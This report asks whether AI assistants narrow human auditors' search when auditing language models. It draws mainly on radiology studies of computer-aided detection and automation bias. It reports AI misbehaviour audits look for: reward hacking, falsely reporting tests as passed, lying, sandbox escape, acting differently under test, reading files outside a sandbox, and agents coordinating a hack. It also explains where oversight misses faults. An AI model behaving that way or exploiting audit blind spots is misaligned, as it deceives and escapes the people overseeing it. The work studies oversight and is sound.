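# Does AI-assisted interpretability narrow auditors' attention to what the assistant flags?

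## What an assisted audit is and what narrowing would mean

A safety audit of a large language model is a planned search for harmful or dishonest behaviour in the model, usually before its developer releases it. One common form is the alignment audit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues define it as a systematic investigation into whether a model that seems well behaved is pursuing objectives nobody wanted. They compare such a model to a corporate spy who does the job well while following a private agenda. Checking only the spy's work would reveal nothing wrong. Auditors therefore also examine the model's training data and the numbers inside the model, and they put it in situations where a hidden aim might show.

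Auditors now do much of this work with the help of a second AI system, the assistant. It goes through records of how the model under audit (the target model) behaved, or through the numbers inside that model, and points out whatever looks suspicious. Anything it points out, whether a transcript, an internal reading or a hypothesis, is a flag. Radiologists have worked in a similar way since 1998, when software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms came into use. Studies of their work have raised the worry that people may search less well where the software has marked nothing, and this may also apply to audits.

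### Who audits, and what they look for

Much auditing happens inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mix of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing (stress-testing the model). Outside organisations also take part. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff of the research organisation Transluce will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI, reviewing how well its internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that staff of four outside organisations will become embedded assessors, and that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised.

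Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives a good picture of what auditors look for. A system card is the document in which a developer publishes its test results. The auditors looked for reward hacking, where a model earns its training reward by a trick instead of doing the task. They also looked for lying, for written reasoning that does not match what the model then does, and for attempts to escape the sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment in which tests run. They checked whether the model recognises that it is being tested, since good behaviour is weaker evidence if it does.

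### Why auditors need help

For that card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigation sessions per model. In each session, an investigator model probed the target model in a simulated scenario, and a separate judge model scored the result on several dozen dimensions. Over the assessment, the company generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, and its experts read hundreds by hand. If those hundreds were all among the tens of thousands generated, people read roughly one transcript in a hundred.

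Investigating a real incident can take even more reading. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, coordinated a multi-day hack of the company Hugging Face. Three people investigated it. According to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about fifty hours of reading. Even if every transcript were only that long, one person would need more than thirty working years to read them all. The team used AI for much of the reading. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports an estimated cost of $400,000 in credits and the investigators' warning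 that relying on AI could weaken the investigation.

An auditor can also look inside the model. A language model turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next words from them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) refers to billions of these values, which no auditor can read in raw form.

### The tools an assistant may use

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. A dictionary for a large model can hold millions of features, and researchers label each one by looking at the text that activates it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, gives the example of feature 96,697, labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", which became active as a model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting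 them.

Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles. An oracle is a language model, usually a further-trained copy of the target model, that takes in activations and answers plain questions about them. For instance, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" It also asked the question with the two options swapped, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last.

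A natural-language autoencoder describes a model's activations in text without needing a question from the auditor. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training favours texts that allow a close rebuild. The method produces hundreds of tokens for every activation, so it is impractical to run on every token of a long transcript, and someone or something has to choose where to apply it.

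In automated test conversations, an AI agent talks to the target model in many invented situations and tries to draw out bad behaviour, without examining the model's internals. In its 2025 work on auditing agents, Anthropic described an agent that holds hundreds of these conversations in parallel, and noted that a human must still review the transcripts it turns up.

Developers also chain these tools together. In the November 2026 audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator model with interpretability tools went through each transcript and a judge model scored the investigator's findings from 1 to 10, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic then reported the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher, which was 43 per cent for awareness of being in a test. An auditor who treats every such score as a flag could spend all her time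 on flagged transcripts.

### The precedent in radiology

The best-studied case of software marking places for a person to judge is computer-aided detection, or CAD, in breast screening. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Computer Aided Detection*. A reader, normally a radiologist, first examines the mammogram without help. The reader then looks at the places the software has marked, checks for anything overlooked, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The software is meant to raise sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers recall) without lowering specificity (the share of healthy cases that they pass).

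Researchers can measure both by giving the same readers the same films with and without the marks and comparing the decisions with the known diagnosis. Some of these studies found that readers became worse at detecting cancers the software had not marked.

An audit divides the labour much as this work does, but it differs in two ways that could matter. The mammogram reader looks over the whole film before any mark appears, whereas a model auditor can never look over everything and often sees the assistant's selection first. The reader also knows what a cancer looks like and makes one decision per patient, while the auditor is looking for an unknown number of faults, some of a kind nobody has described before. Both differences suggest that flags would steer an auditor more strongly than marks steer a radiologist, but that is a guess from the set-up and needs evidence from audits.

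### One audit, four faults

Suppose an auditor has a week to examine a model that a company wants to use as a coding helper. The model has four faults:

- A: it reports that tests passed when it never ran them.
- B: it endorses a bad plan if the user claims to be senior.
- C: it opens password files that it does not need.
- D: it behaves more carefully when something in the text suggests a test.

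The assistant flags A and B. It also flags some transcripts where a feature labelled "deception" is highly active, though the model was only helping a user write a detective story. Assistant coverage, the share of real faults that the assistant flags, is two out of four, or 50 per cent. C and D are unflagged faults.

At the end of the week the auditor reports A, B and the detective story. Her sensitivity is 50 per cent, since she found two of the four real faults. The detective story is a commission error, because she accepted a wrong flag as a real fault. Specificity is the share of sound models that she correctly passes, so an audit of one unsound model cannot measure it. If she examined ten sound models and passed nine, her specificity would be 90 per cent.

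That leaves C and D, which she missed. An omission error means missing a real fault because the assistant was silent about it, so the term is hard to apply without knowing why she missed them. The clean report on file access may have discouraged her from looking for C, or she may have missed it for unrelated reasons, and her own report would be the same in either case.

Comparing many auditors avoids this problem. In a hypothetical example, 200 equally skilled auditors each have the same week to work, half of them alone and half with the assistant's flags.

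| Fault | Does the assistant flag it? | Auditors who find it alone (of 100) | Auditors who find it with the flags (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 60 | 90 |
| B | yes | 30 | 80 |
| C | no | 50 | 20 |
| D | no | 10 | 10 |

Thirty fewer auditors find C when they can see the flags, and this drop is what narrowing means. Eighty of the assisted auditors miss C, but about fifty of them would have missed it anyway, so only about thirty make an omission error, and nobody can tell which thirty. The assistant fails to flag D and nearly everyone misses it, but the flags do no harm there because no fewer auditors find D with the flags than without them.

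### Narrowing as a claim about cause

Narrowing means that an auditor finds fewer unflagged faults with the assistant's flags than she would have found unaided. For each unflagged fault, let *p*₀ be the chance that she finds it unaided and *p*₁ the chance that she finds it with the flags in view. Narrowing on that fault is *p*₀ − *p*₁, which is 0.3 for C and zero for D. The sum over all unflagged faults is the average number of extra faults she misses per audit because of the flags, here 0.3.

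Under this definition, which faults count as unflagged depends on the assistant's output, so researchers have to run the assistant for the unaided group as well, without showing that group the results. They also have to compare different people, or the same person on different models, because, as Anthropic points out about auditing exercises of this kind, someone who has learned the answer cannot do the same one again.

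An assistant can miss things without narrowing auditors' attention, and the two problems are easy to confuse in real incidents. While testing Claude Fable 5.1, an outside partner caught the model reading files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. Anthropic says its internal evaluations did not catch this. The case shows a gap in what the automated audit covered, but it is not evidence of narrowing, because nothing in it indicates that Anthropic's staff would have found the behaviour if they had worked without the automated audit.

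Believing a wrong flag is also separate from narrowing. The auditor who reports the detective story has made a commission error, but she could still have searched everywhere else as well as ever. She could also narrow her search without believing anything false, if she recognized that the flag was wrong but spent two days confirming it and had no time left for password files.

The example of the two lost days also shows how narrowing differs from automation bias, which means giving a machine's output, or its lack of output, more weight than its accuracy warrants. Alberdi and colleagues use the term for the outcome, in which a person makes more errors with the machine's help than without it. They credit the distinction between omission and commission errors to a study of pilots in simulated flight. Automation bias can cause narrowing, but so can a shortage of time, even when an auditor trusts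 the assistant exactly as much as they should. Alberdi and colleagues caution against blaming such effects on users' lack of discipline, since some may be inevitable and easier to counter through the tool's design.

The effect could instead be a gain. If the assistant deals with A and B by Tuesday, the auditor has the rest of the week for an open search, and *p*₁ could be higher than *p*₀. Checking a flag can also lead her to a nearby fault that the assistant missed.

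How much narrowing can harm an audit depends on *p*₀, which is close to zero for some faults. An auditor who reads 300 transcripts at random has about a 6 per cent chance of seeing a fault that appears in one transcript in 5,000, so flags can hardly make her worse at finding it. If the fault appears in one transcript in twenty, she will see it about fifteen times, and an assistant that draws her away from it does real damage. People without an AI assistant can also find well-hidden faults. Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal an objective, a so-called planted fault, and gave it to four human teams, three of which uncovered the objective. "Unaided" means that no AI system chose what the auditor would look at, so it covers those teams even though their tools included sparse autoencoders.

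## How readers of mammograms do when the computer prompt is right and when it is wrong

Radiology researchers can estimate the chance of finding an unflagged fault without the flags (*p*₀) and with them (*p*₁). They have old mammograms, know from biopsies or later screening rounds which women had cancer, and can run the software beforehand to see which cancers it marks. Radiologists call these marks prompts, and a cancer without a prompt corresponds to an unflagged fault.

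### Cancers that the older software missed

In a British trial published in 2004, Taylor and colleagues had 50 readers examine 180 cases twice, once with prompts from a computer-aided detection (CAD) system called R2 ImageChecker and once without. On average, the prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) wanted to know what readers did when the software was wrong, but it had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few for their purpose.

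They therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, in which the software made far more errors. It marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11, and marked nothing on 9. Twenty readers from the trial read the new set with prompts and recalled 52 per cent of the cancers, compared with 76 per cent for readers with prompts in the trial.

To check whether the new films were simply harder, the researchers gave them to 19 other readers without prompts, who recalled 68 per cent of the cancers. The gap between the two groups of readers was widest on films where the software had marked nothing.

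| What the software did | Number of cancers | Correct recalls without prompts | Correct recalls with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 46% | 21% |

For the nine unmarked cancers, *p*₀ − *p*₁ is 0.25. Some of those cancers may have been impossible for any reader to detect. Six experienced readers reviewed the films knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers used their comments to exclude six cancers as probably undetectable. Among the remaining unmarked cancers, readers without prompts recalled 54 per cent and readers with prompts recalled 33 per cent, which is still a drop of 21 points.

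A weakness of the study is that the two conditions had different readers, who were not randomly assigned. The readers with prompts also did worse, by 9 points, on the cancers that the software had marked correctly, where prompts should have helped if they had any effect. That gap was not statistically significant, but if it means that this group was more reluctant to recall anyone, the missing prompts may account for closer to 16 of the 25 points. The group's specificity was also slightly higher (90 against 86 per cent, again not significant), which would fit this explanation.

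The readers' earlier experience with the software probably mattered too. Each of the trial's sets of 60 cases had only one or two cancers with no prompt anywhere on the film. The new set had nine, and the researchers did not warn the readers. Ten of the 20 readers filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful than before. Alberdi and colleagues point out that treating a film without prompts as probably normal can be a rational policy. It had served these readers well in the trial, and they had no sign that it had stopped working. An auditor would be in much the same position if an assistant that had done well on earlier models did badly on a new one.

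### The same readers with and without prompts

The original trial allows a cleaner comparison, because every reader saw every case with and without prompts, in random order and at least a week apart. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) went back to the paper forms on which the readers had marked suspicious features. They left out 14 cancers that all 50 readers had recalled in both conditions. The 45 cancers they analysed had 82 separate visible features, and the software had correctly prompted 48 of them.

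With prompts, readers marked correctly prompted features 1.6 percentage points more often than without them, but marked cancer features the software failed to prompt 4.7 points less often. Both changes were statistically significant, but the average change was not. The 4.7-point drop means that a reader misses roughly one extra feature for every 21 such features.

This is the most direct measurement of narrowing in the older CAD work. The same readers read the same films in both conditions, so differences between readers or films can't explain the drop, and the random order rules out most practice effects. But the result comes from a single trial with one CAD system, and the readers had not used CAD before.

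Readers also marked healthy tissue 12.3 points more often when they could see a prompt on it, and judged it suspicious 4.9 points more often. The forms showed that in about 13.5 per cent of the recalls in these cancer cases, the reader recalled the woman because of something on the film other than her cancer. The number of such recalls was the same with and without prompts. Similarly, an auditor could reject an unsound model only because of a fault it did not have, and the audit would count as a success if only the verdict were scored.

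Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, used the same trial to work out which readers gain from prompts and which lose. They measured a reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, using the readings without prompts. A reader who recalls every woman with cancer and no healthy woman scores 1, and one who recalls women at random scores 0. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. They measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without prompts.

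The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how likely a reader of a given skill was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without prompts, and looked at where the two estimates differed. With prompts, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most skilled readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder cancers (3.4 to 25.7).

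The evidence that prompts harmed the best readers rests on few decisions. Without prompts, these six readers recalled 40 per cent of the 15 harder cancers, against 29 per cent for everyone else; with prompts, they recalled about 26 per cent. That drop of 14.5 points is about 13 decisions out of at most 90. The researchers also chose the cutoff between the groups after seeing where their statistical model showed harm. People who score highest in one session also tend to do a little worse in another, whatever tool they use, because part of a high score is luck. Povyakalo and colleagues think luck played little part, since skill and sensitivity were not significantly related in the readings without prompts, but the p-value was 0.08, so this is weak evidence.

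It is also unclear whether narrowed attention caused the harm. The software had correctly prompted 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones, so missing prompts are a plausible cause. Yet when the researchers split the cancers by whether the prompt was correct, they found no significant effect in either group. The 2008 analysis, which measured skill over both sessions to reduce the effect of luck, estimated that the best readers did worse on some features that the software had marked correctly. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that prompts may distract such readers, and that readers who have seen many false prompts may learn to discount a doubtful spot once the software marks it. These results give no reason to assume that skill protects readers or auditors.

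### Why prompted cancers do better anyway

*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports a much larger gap. Eight trained readers examined about 10,000 mammograms taken in 1996, each first without prompts and then with them. They recalled 97 of the 119 cancers that had a prompt in the right place (82 per cent) and 29 of the 193 other cancers (15 per cent).

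The 67-point difference does not isolate the effect of the prompts, because most of the prompted cancers were ones that doctors had already found in 1996. The software correctly prompted 80 of those 85 cancers, but only 17 per cent of the cancers found later. Many of these women were diagnosed only years after the 1996 mammogram, when the cancer had had time to grow.

Some invented figures show how large a gap this alone can produce. Suppose that readers ignore the prompts completely, and that they recall 90 per cent of the cancers found in 1996 and 15 per cent of the later ones. They will then recall 65 per cent of the correctly prompted cancers and 17 per cent of the others. This 48-point gap arises without any effect from the prompts, because the cancers that are easier for readers to detect are also easier for the software to detect.

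It is equally unsafe to draw the opposite conclusion, that missing prompts did not mislead the readers. Gilbert and colleagues take it as a sign of this that readers recalled 29 cancers without a correct prompt, but the readers might have recalled 40 such cancers if they had never used the software. They made one recall decision per case, after seeing the prompts, so the study gives *p*₁ but not *p*₀. An audit has the same problem if auditors report most of the flagged faults and few of the unflagged ones. An assistant will probably flag the obvious faults, which auditors might have found without it.

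### Wrong advice about the whole case

Some newer systems go beyond marking places on a film and suggest a judgement. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond when that suggestion is wrong. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying what a mammogram shows. Each mammogram had a rating beside it that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

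The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly. The figures for average experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Average experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

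More experienced readers were more accurate only when the system's suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right. The least experienced readers were the most likely to follow the system when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

Readers saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so there is again no *p*₀, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest. They are unlikely to have been hard enough to explain a 60-point drop. A more serious limit, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, is that the AI was simulated. The experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from a new AI product, so its figures do not carry over directly to a system in daily use.

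This is also indirect evidence about whether attention narrows, because accepting a wrong rating is not the same as searching less. The closest parallel is a rating that is too low, since it resembles an assistant's report that finds no fault in a model that has one.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a smaller experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly moved 30 per cent of the AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1 per cent) when they saw the rating before forming a view. When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct first judgement for the wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9 per cent).

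Looking at the mammogram before seeing the computer prompt made hardly any difference in this experiment. That is a weak reason to doubt that auditors are easier to steer because they often see the assistant's selection first. The experiment had only six readers and tested whether they changed a rating, whereas an auditor has to decide where to search.

### Screening readers with a current AI system

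The most recent study again tests marks on the mammogram, but with modern AI software instead of CAD. In *Automation bias in action* (full paper in *Radiology*, July 2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first judged 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with a commercial system from Lunit, which scores suspicious regions out of 100 and, in this study, displayed a prompt on any region that scored 10 or more.

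The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It correctly marked 26 of the 40 cancers and missed the other 14. It also placed false prompts on 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

The readers' median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the AI missed fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it, or from ten cancers found to five or six. Their median specificity on the 14 healthy cases with false prompts rose from 21 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it, or from three cases correctly cleared to five or six. Both changes were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

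The rise in specificity is strange, because false prompts should produce more needless recalls, and in the older British trial they did make readers more suspicious. Here, readers could see the AI's score for each prompt, and low scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case on which the AI placed three prompts, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region on it without the AI, and only two did with it.

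The readers may instead have become more reluctant to recall patients by the second session, which would raise specificity and lower sensitivity without any narrowing of attention. The design cannot rule this out, because all ten readers worked unaided first and with AI second. The effect of the AI therefore can't be separated from anything else that changed over those six weeks, such as practice with the test set or a stricter personal standard. If half the readers had started with the AI, the researchers could have separated its effect from that of the order. Memory is a less likely cause, since a reader who remembered a case would be more inclined to repeat the earlier decision than to reverse it. The 26 correctly marked cancers offer a partial check, because a general reluctance should reduce recalls there too, unless the prompts offset it.

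The eye-tracking somewhat supports the view that the AI was responsible. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as reporting that visual search changed only where the AI was wrong. A general change between sessions should have appeared in every kind of case. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI (p = 0.03). On the healthy cases with false prompts, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56.

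These changes are small. Over 25 seconds, the median reading time for cases without prompts, the lower rate reduces the total by less than one fixation. That alone seems unlikely to have made the median reader miss four or five cancers out of 14. Some readers may have looked directly at a cancer and decided against recall because the AI had not marked it.

The mix of cases in the test set affects how well the result applies to routine screening. Two thirds of the cases were cancers, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in routine screening. Since the readers saw the same cases both times, the mix alone cannot have caused the fall, but it may have changed its size. Readers who expect many cancers will recall many cases, as the unaided specificity of 21 per cent on the falsely prompted cases suggests, and so have more recalls to give up. But the AI was wrong on 28 of 60 cases, and if readers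 noticed, they may have relied on it less than they would on a system that is nearly always right.

Because the researchers chose how often the AI would fail, the study also cannot show whether readers find more or fewer cancers overall when they use AI. A week later, *Radiology* published a study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists, as Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* The two findings are compatible if the AI marks most cancers correctly and readers do worse with it only on the rest.

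The readers knew mammography well but had little experience of working with AI. It is unclear how this affected the result. New users have not yet learned what kinds of cancer the system tends to miss, so they might do better with time. But long use of a reliable system can also make readers rely on it more. In an editorial accompanying the paper, Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good results may overlook a change in the system's performance after a software update. Something similar seems to have happened to the readers in 2004, who kept trusting the prompts after they had become much less complete.

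Taib and colleagues call their work a pilot study, and the size of the effect is another reason for caution. The 32-point fall is nearly seven times the 4.7 points in the British trial. The two figures are not quite comparable, since one counts recalled patients and the other counts marks on single features, and radiologists may well trust a modern system more than they trusted CAD. Still, the British trial had five times as many readers and randomized the order of the sessions, so its smaller figure is better supported, even though its software is more than twenty years old.

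## How prompts change where readers look and when they stop

Taib and colleagues recorded small changes in gaze, which do not settle how a missing prompt leads a reader to overlook a cancer. At least four processes could explain it, and each leads to different predictions.

| Process | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Prompts draw the eye | Readers look longer at marked places and less elsewhere. They miss unmarked cancers because they never look at them, and only on films that have marks. |
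| The search ends sooner | Readers leave a film soon after dealing with its prompts, or sooner still if it has none. They miss whatever they would have reached last. |
| Silence counts as evidence of health | Readers miss more cancers where there is no prompt, and more so the more they trust the software. They may look straight at a cancer and dismiss it. |
| The threshold rises | Readers want stronger evidence before recalling anyone, so they recall fewer women with unmarked cancers and also fewer healthy women. |

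The processes overlap, since a reader who takes the absence of marks as evidence of health has a reason both to stop searching sooner and to require stronger evidence of disease. But where the marks direct readers' attention probably doesn't fully explain the gap Alberdi and colleagues found in their 2004 study, because that gap was widest on films with no marks.

### Where readers look

Jessie Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms with and without AI support. The mammograms came from 150 women, 75 of whom had breast cancer. With AI, the radiologists spent more time on regions that contained actual lesions, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025). AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that this time rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds, while the share of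 the breast on which they fixed their gaze fell from 11.1 to 9.5 per cent. Total reading time hardly changed.

Accuracy nevertheless improved. The area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.93 to 0.97 (p < 0.001). AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy woman. Sensitivity rose from 81.7 to 87.2 per cent and specificity from 89 to 91.1 per cent, though neither change was statistically significant.

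Looking less at the rest of the breast is therefore not harmful in itself. Even without AI, these readers fixated on only about a ninth of the breast, so they may have searched places where they never fixated. The averages do not show how well readers detected cancers that the AI missed.

Readers did not look at the lesion any sooner with AI. They first looked at it after 3.8 seconds with AI and 3.4 seconds without, a difference that could easily be chance. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes the researchers' explanation that readers probably searched as usual at first and looked at the marked regions only after clicking a button to display the marks.

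A pilot study of chest X-rays found nearly the opposite pattern. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues showed three radiologists 180 images, 120 of them with a single nodule or mass. Boxes supposedly drawn by an AI were on screen from the start in one session and absent in the other. On the 96 images where a box correctly marked the lesion, the radiologists first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with the boxes, spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. A study of bowel scans described in AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) likewise found that prompts led readers to look at polyps sooner and read for longer.

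Prompts evidently do not always narrow a search, but the chest study is weak evidence that they widen it. The session with boxes always came first, so readers may have taken longer because the images were new to them. The researchers also analysed gaze only where the box was correct, and a reader might carefully check the area around a correct box but still pass quickly over an image with no box.

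Even without prompts, readers often miss things they have looked at. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, cite a finding that readers never look directly at roughly a third of the lung nodules they miss in cancer screening, which implies that they do look at the other two thirds. They also describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then marked where they had looked. Participants were no more accurate than when they guessed where somebody else had looked. An auditor's sense of having searched everywhere may be just as unreliable.

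### Stopping after a find

Radiologists have known since the 1960s that finding one abnormality makes a reader more likely to miss another in the same image. They call this satisfaction of search, after the original theory that readers feel satisfied and stop searching.

Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, tested the theory with faint, half-transparent faces hidden in pictures of forests. Some faces were easy to spot and others hard, and each picture had versions with one face or both. Sixty people without medical training found the hard face in 58.3 per cent of pictures when it was alone and in 48.1 per cent when an easy face was also present. Eighteen radiologists did the same task, and their rate fell from 68.5 to 50 per cent.

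Stopping early seems to explain part of this. When the untrained participants missed the hard face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only face, but only 12.8 seconds if they had already found an easy one. The drop was also smaller for people who usually kept searching longer after a first find.

Older experiments with real medical images gave more mixed results. In one, radiologists missed more abnormalities when researchers added an obvious nodule to a chest X-ray, but they spent just as long on the image. In a later study of chest CT scans, which consist of many slices, total time again stayed about the same, but readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the added nodule and 12 seconds less on the others. Measuring only the total time of an audit could miss a similar shift in where auditors look.

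*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews two other explanations. A first find may prime people to look for more of the same, or it may use up attention and memory that they need for the next target. The review cites a study of chest X-rays in which readers had looked at about 90 per cent of the abnormalities they missed. Early stopping alone can't easily explain those misses. If priming matters in audits, an auditor who has just confirmed a flag about lying may notice further lies more easily than unsafe file access.

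A correct flag can trigger satisfaction of search by giving the auditor a first find. It adds to her misses only if she would not have found that fault herself, because finding it unaided would have had the same effect. The untrained participants found 95 per cent of the easy faces unaided, so flagging those faces would have made almost no difference. In the hypothetical audit of 200 auditors, flags raised the share who found fault A from 60 to 90 per cent. If a first find lowers detection of other targets by ten points, as it did in the forest pictures, those extra finds would lower the overall detection rate for another fault by about three points. Detection of fault C fell by 30 points, which would need some other cause as well.

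### A higher threshold or poorer discrimination

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for missing a cancer. It assumes that every film produces some level of suspicion in the reader, and that films with cancer produce more on average. The reader recalls the woman if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. A reader can miss more cancers because she finds it harder to tell the two groups of films apart, or because she has raised her threshold.

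Let *H* be the hit rate, which is the same as sensitivity, and *F* the false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity. The function *z* turns each share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then, if suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups:

- discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- the threshold, or criterion, is *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

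A reader with 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms has a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0. If she only becomes more cautious, *c* rises and *d′* stays at 2. If she instead passes half of the films without reading them and judges the rest as before, both rates halve, *c* rises to 0.8 and *d′* falls to 1.2. Unfinished searches can therefore look partly like caution, but the fall in *d′* distinguishes them from it.

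In the 2004 study, readers without prompts recalled an average of 68 per cent of cancers and 14 per cent of healthy women, while readers with prompts recalled 52 and 10 per cent. These rates give a *d′* of 1.55 without prompts and 1.33 with them, and a *c* of 0.31 without prompts and 0.62 with them. If only their threshold had changed, the readers with prompts would have recalled about 60 per cent of the cancers, so greater caution accounts for roughly half of the 16-point gap. This split is rough because the two groups were different people.

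Prompts can make readers more cautious even when they don't mark a location on the image. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had 152 students examine mammograms with a message beside each image instead of a mark on it. Ten per cent of the images contained a simulated cancer, and the message was right about two thirds of these. The students were much less willing to report a cancer when the message did not point to one (*c* was higher), but *d′* did not change significantly on average. They missed more cancers on images without a positive message than on images with one, and this gap was larger when the images without one carried a message that cancer was absent or unlikely than when they carried no message. An assistant's report of "no problems found" may therefore discourage an auditor from reporting a problem more than no report would. However, the students never worked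 without the software, so the experiment cannot show how many cancers the messages made them miss.

The chest X-ray pilot includes that comparison, but for only a few lesions. Matsumoto and colleagues put no box on 12 images with a lesion and 48 healthy images. Each cell in the table gives the result from the session without boxes, then from the session with them. The values of *d′* and *c* are calculated from the published percentages.

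| Radiologist | Unboxed lesions found (of 12) | False alarms on unboxed healthy images (of 48) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, then 8 | 3, then 13 | 1.74, then 1.04 | 0.66, then 0.09 |
| 2 | 8, then 2 | 17, then 1 | 0.80, then 1.07 | −0.03, then 1.50 |
| 3 | 5, then 7 | 2, then 6 | 1.52, then 1.36 | 0.97, then 0.47 |

Radiologist 2 found six fewer lesions with the boxes but did not become worse at telling lesions from healthy tissue. This radiologist apparently took the absence of a box to mean there was no lesion, and agreed with the boxes in about 95 per cent of cases over the whole session. The other two became more willing to report something where there was no box. Together, the three found 20 of 36 lesions without boxes and 17 with them, but these totals combine very different reactions, and twelve lesions are too few to establish a pattern.

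The remedy for narrowing depends on this distinction. An auditor who has become too cautious could recover some of the missed faults by reporting weaker suspicions, though she would also raise more false alarms. Reporting weaker suspicions would not help her find faults in a transcript she never opened.

### When faults are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the 2005 experiment that established it, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent. The miss rate rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

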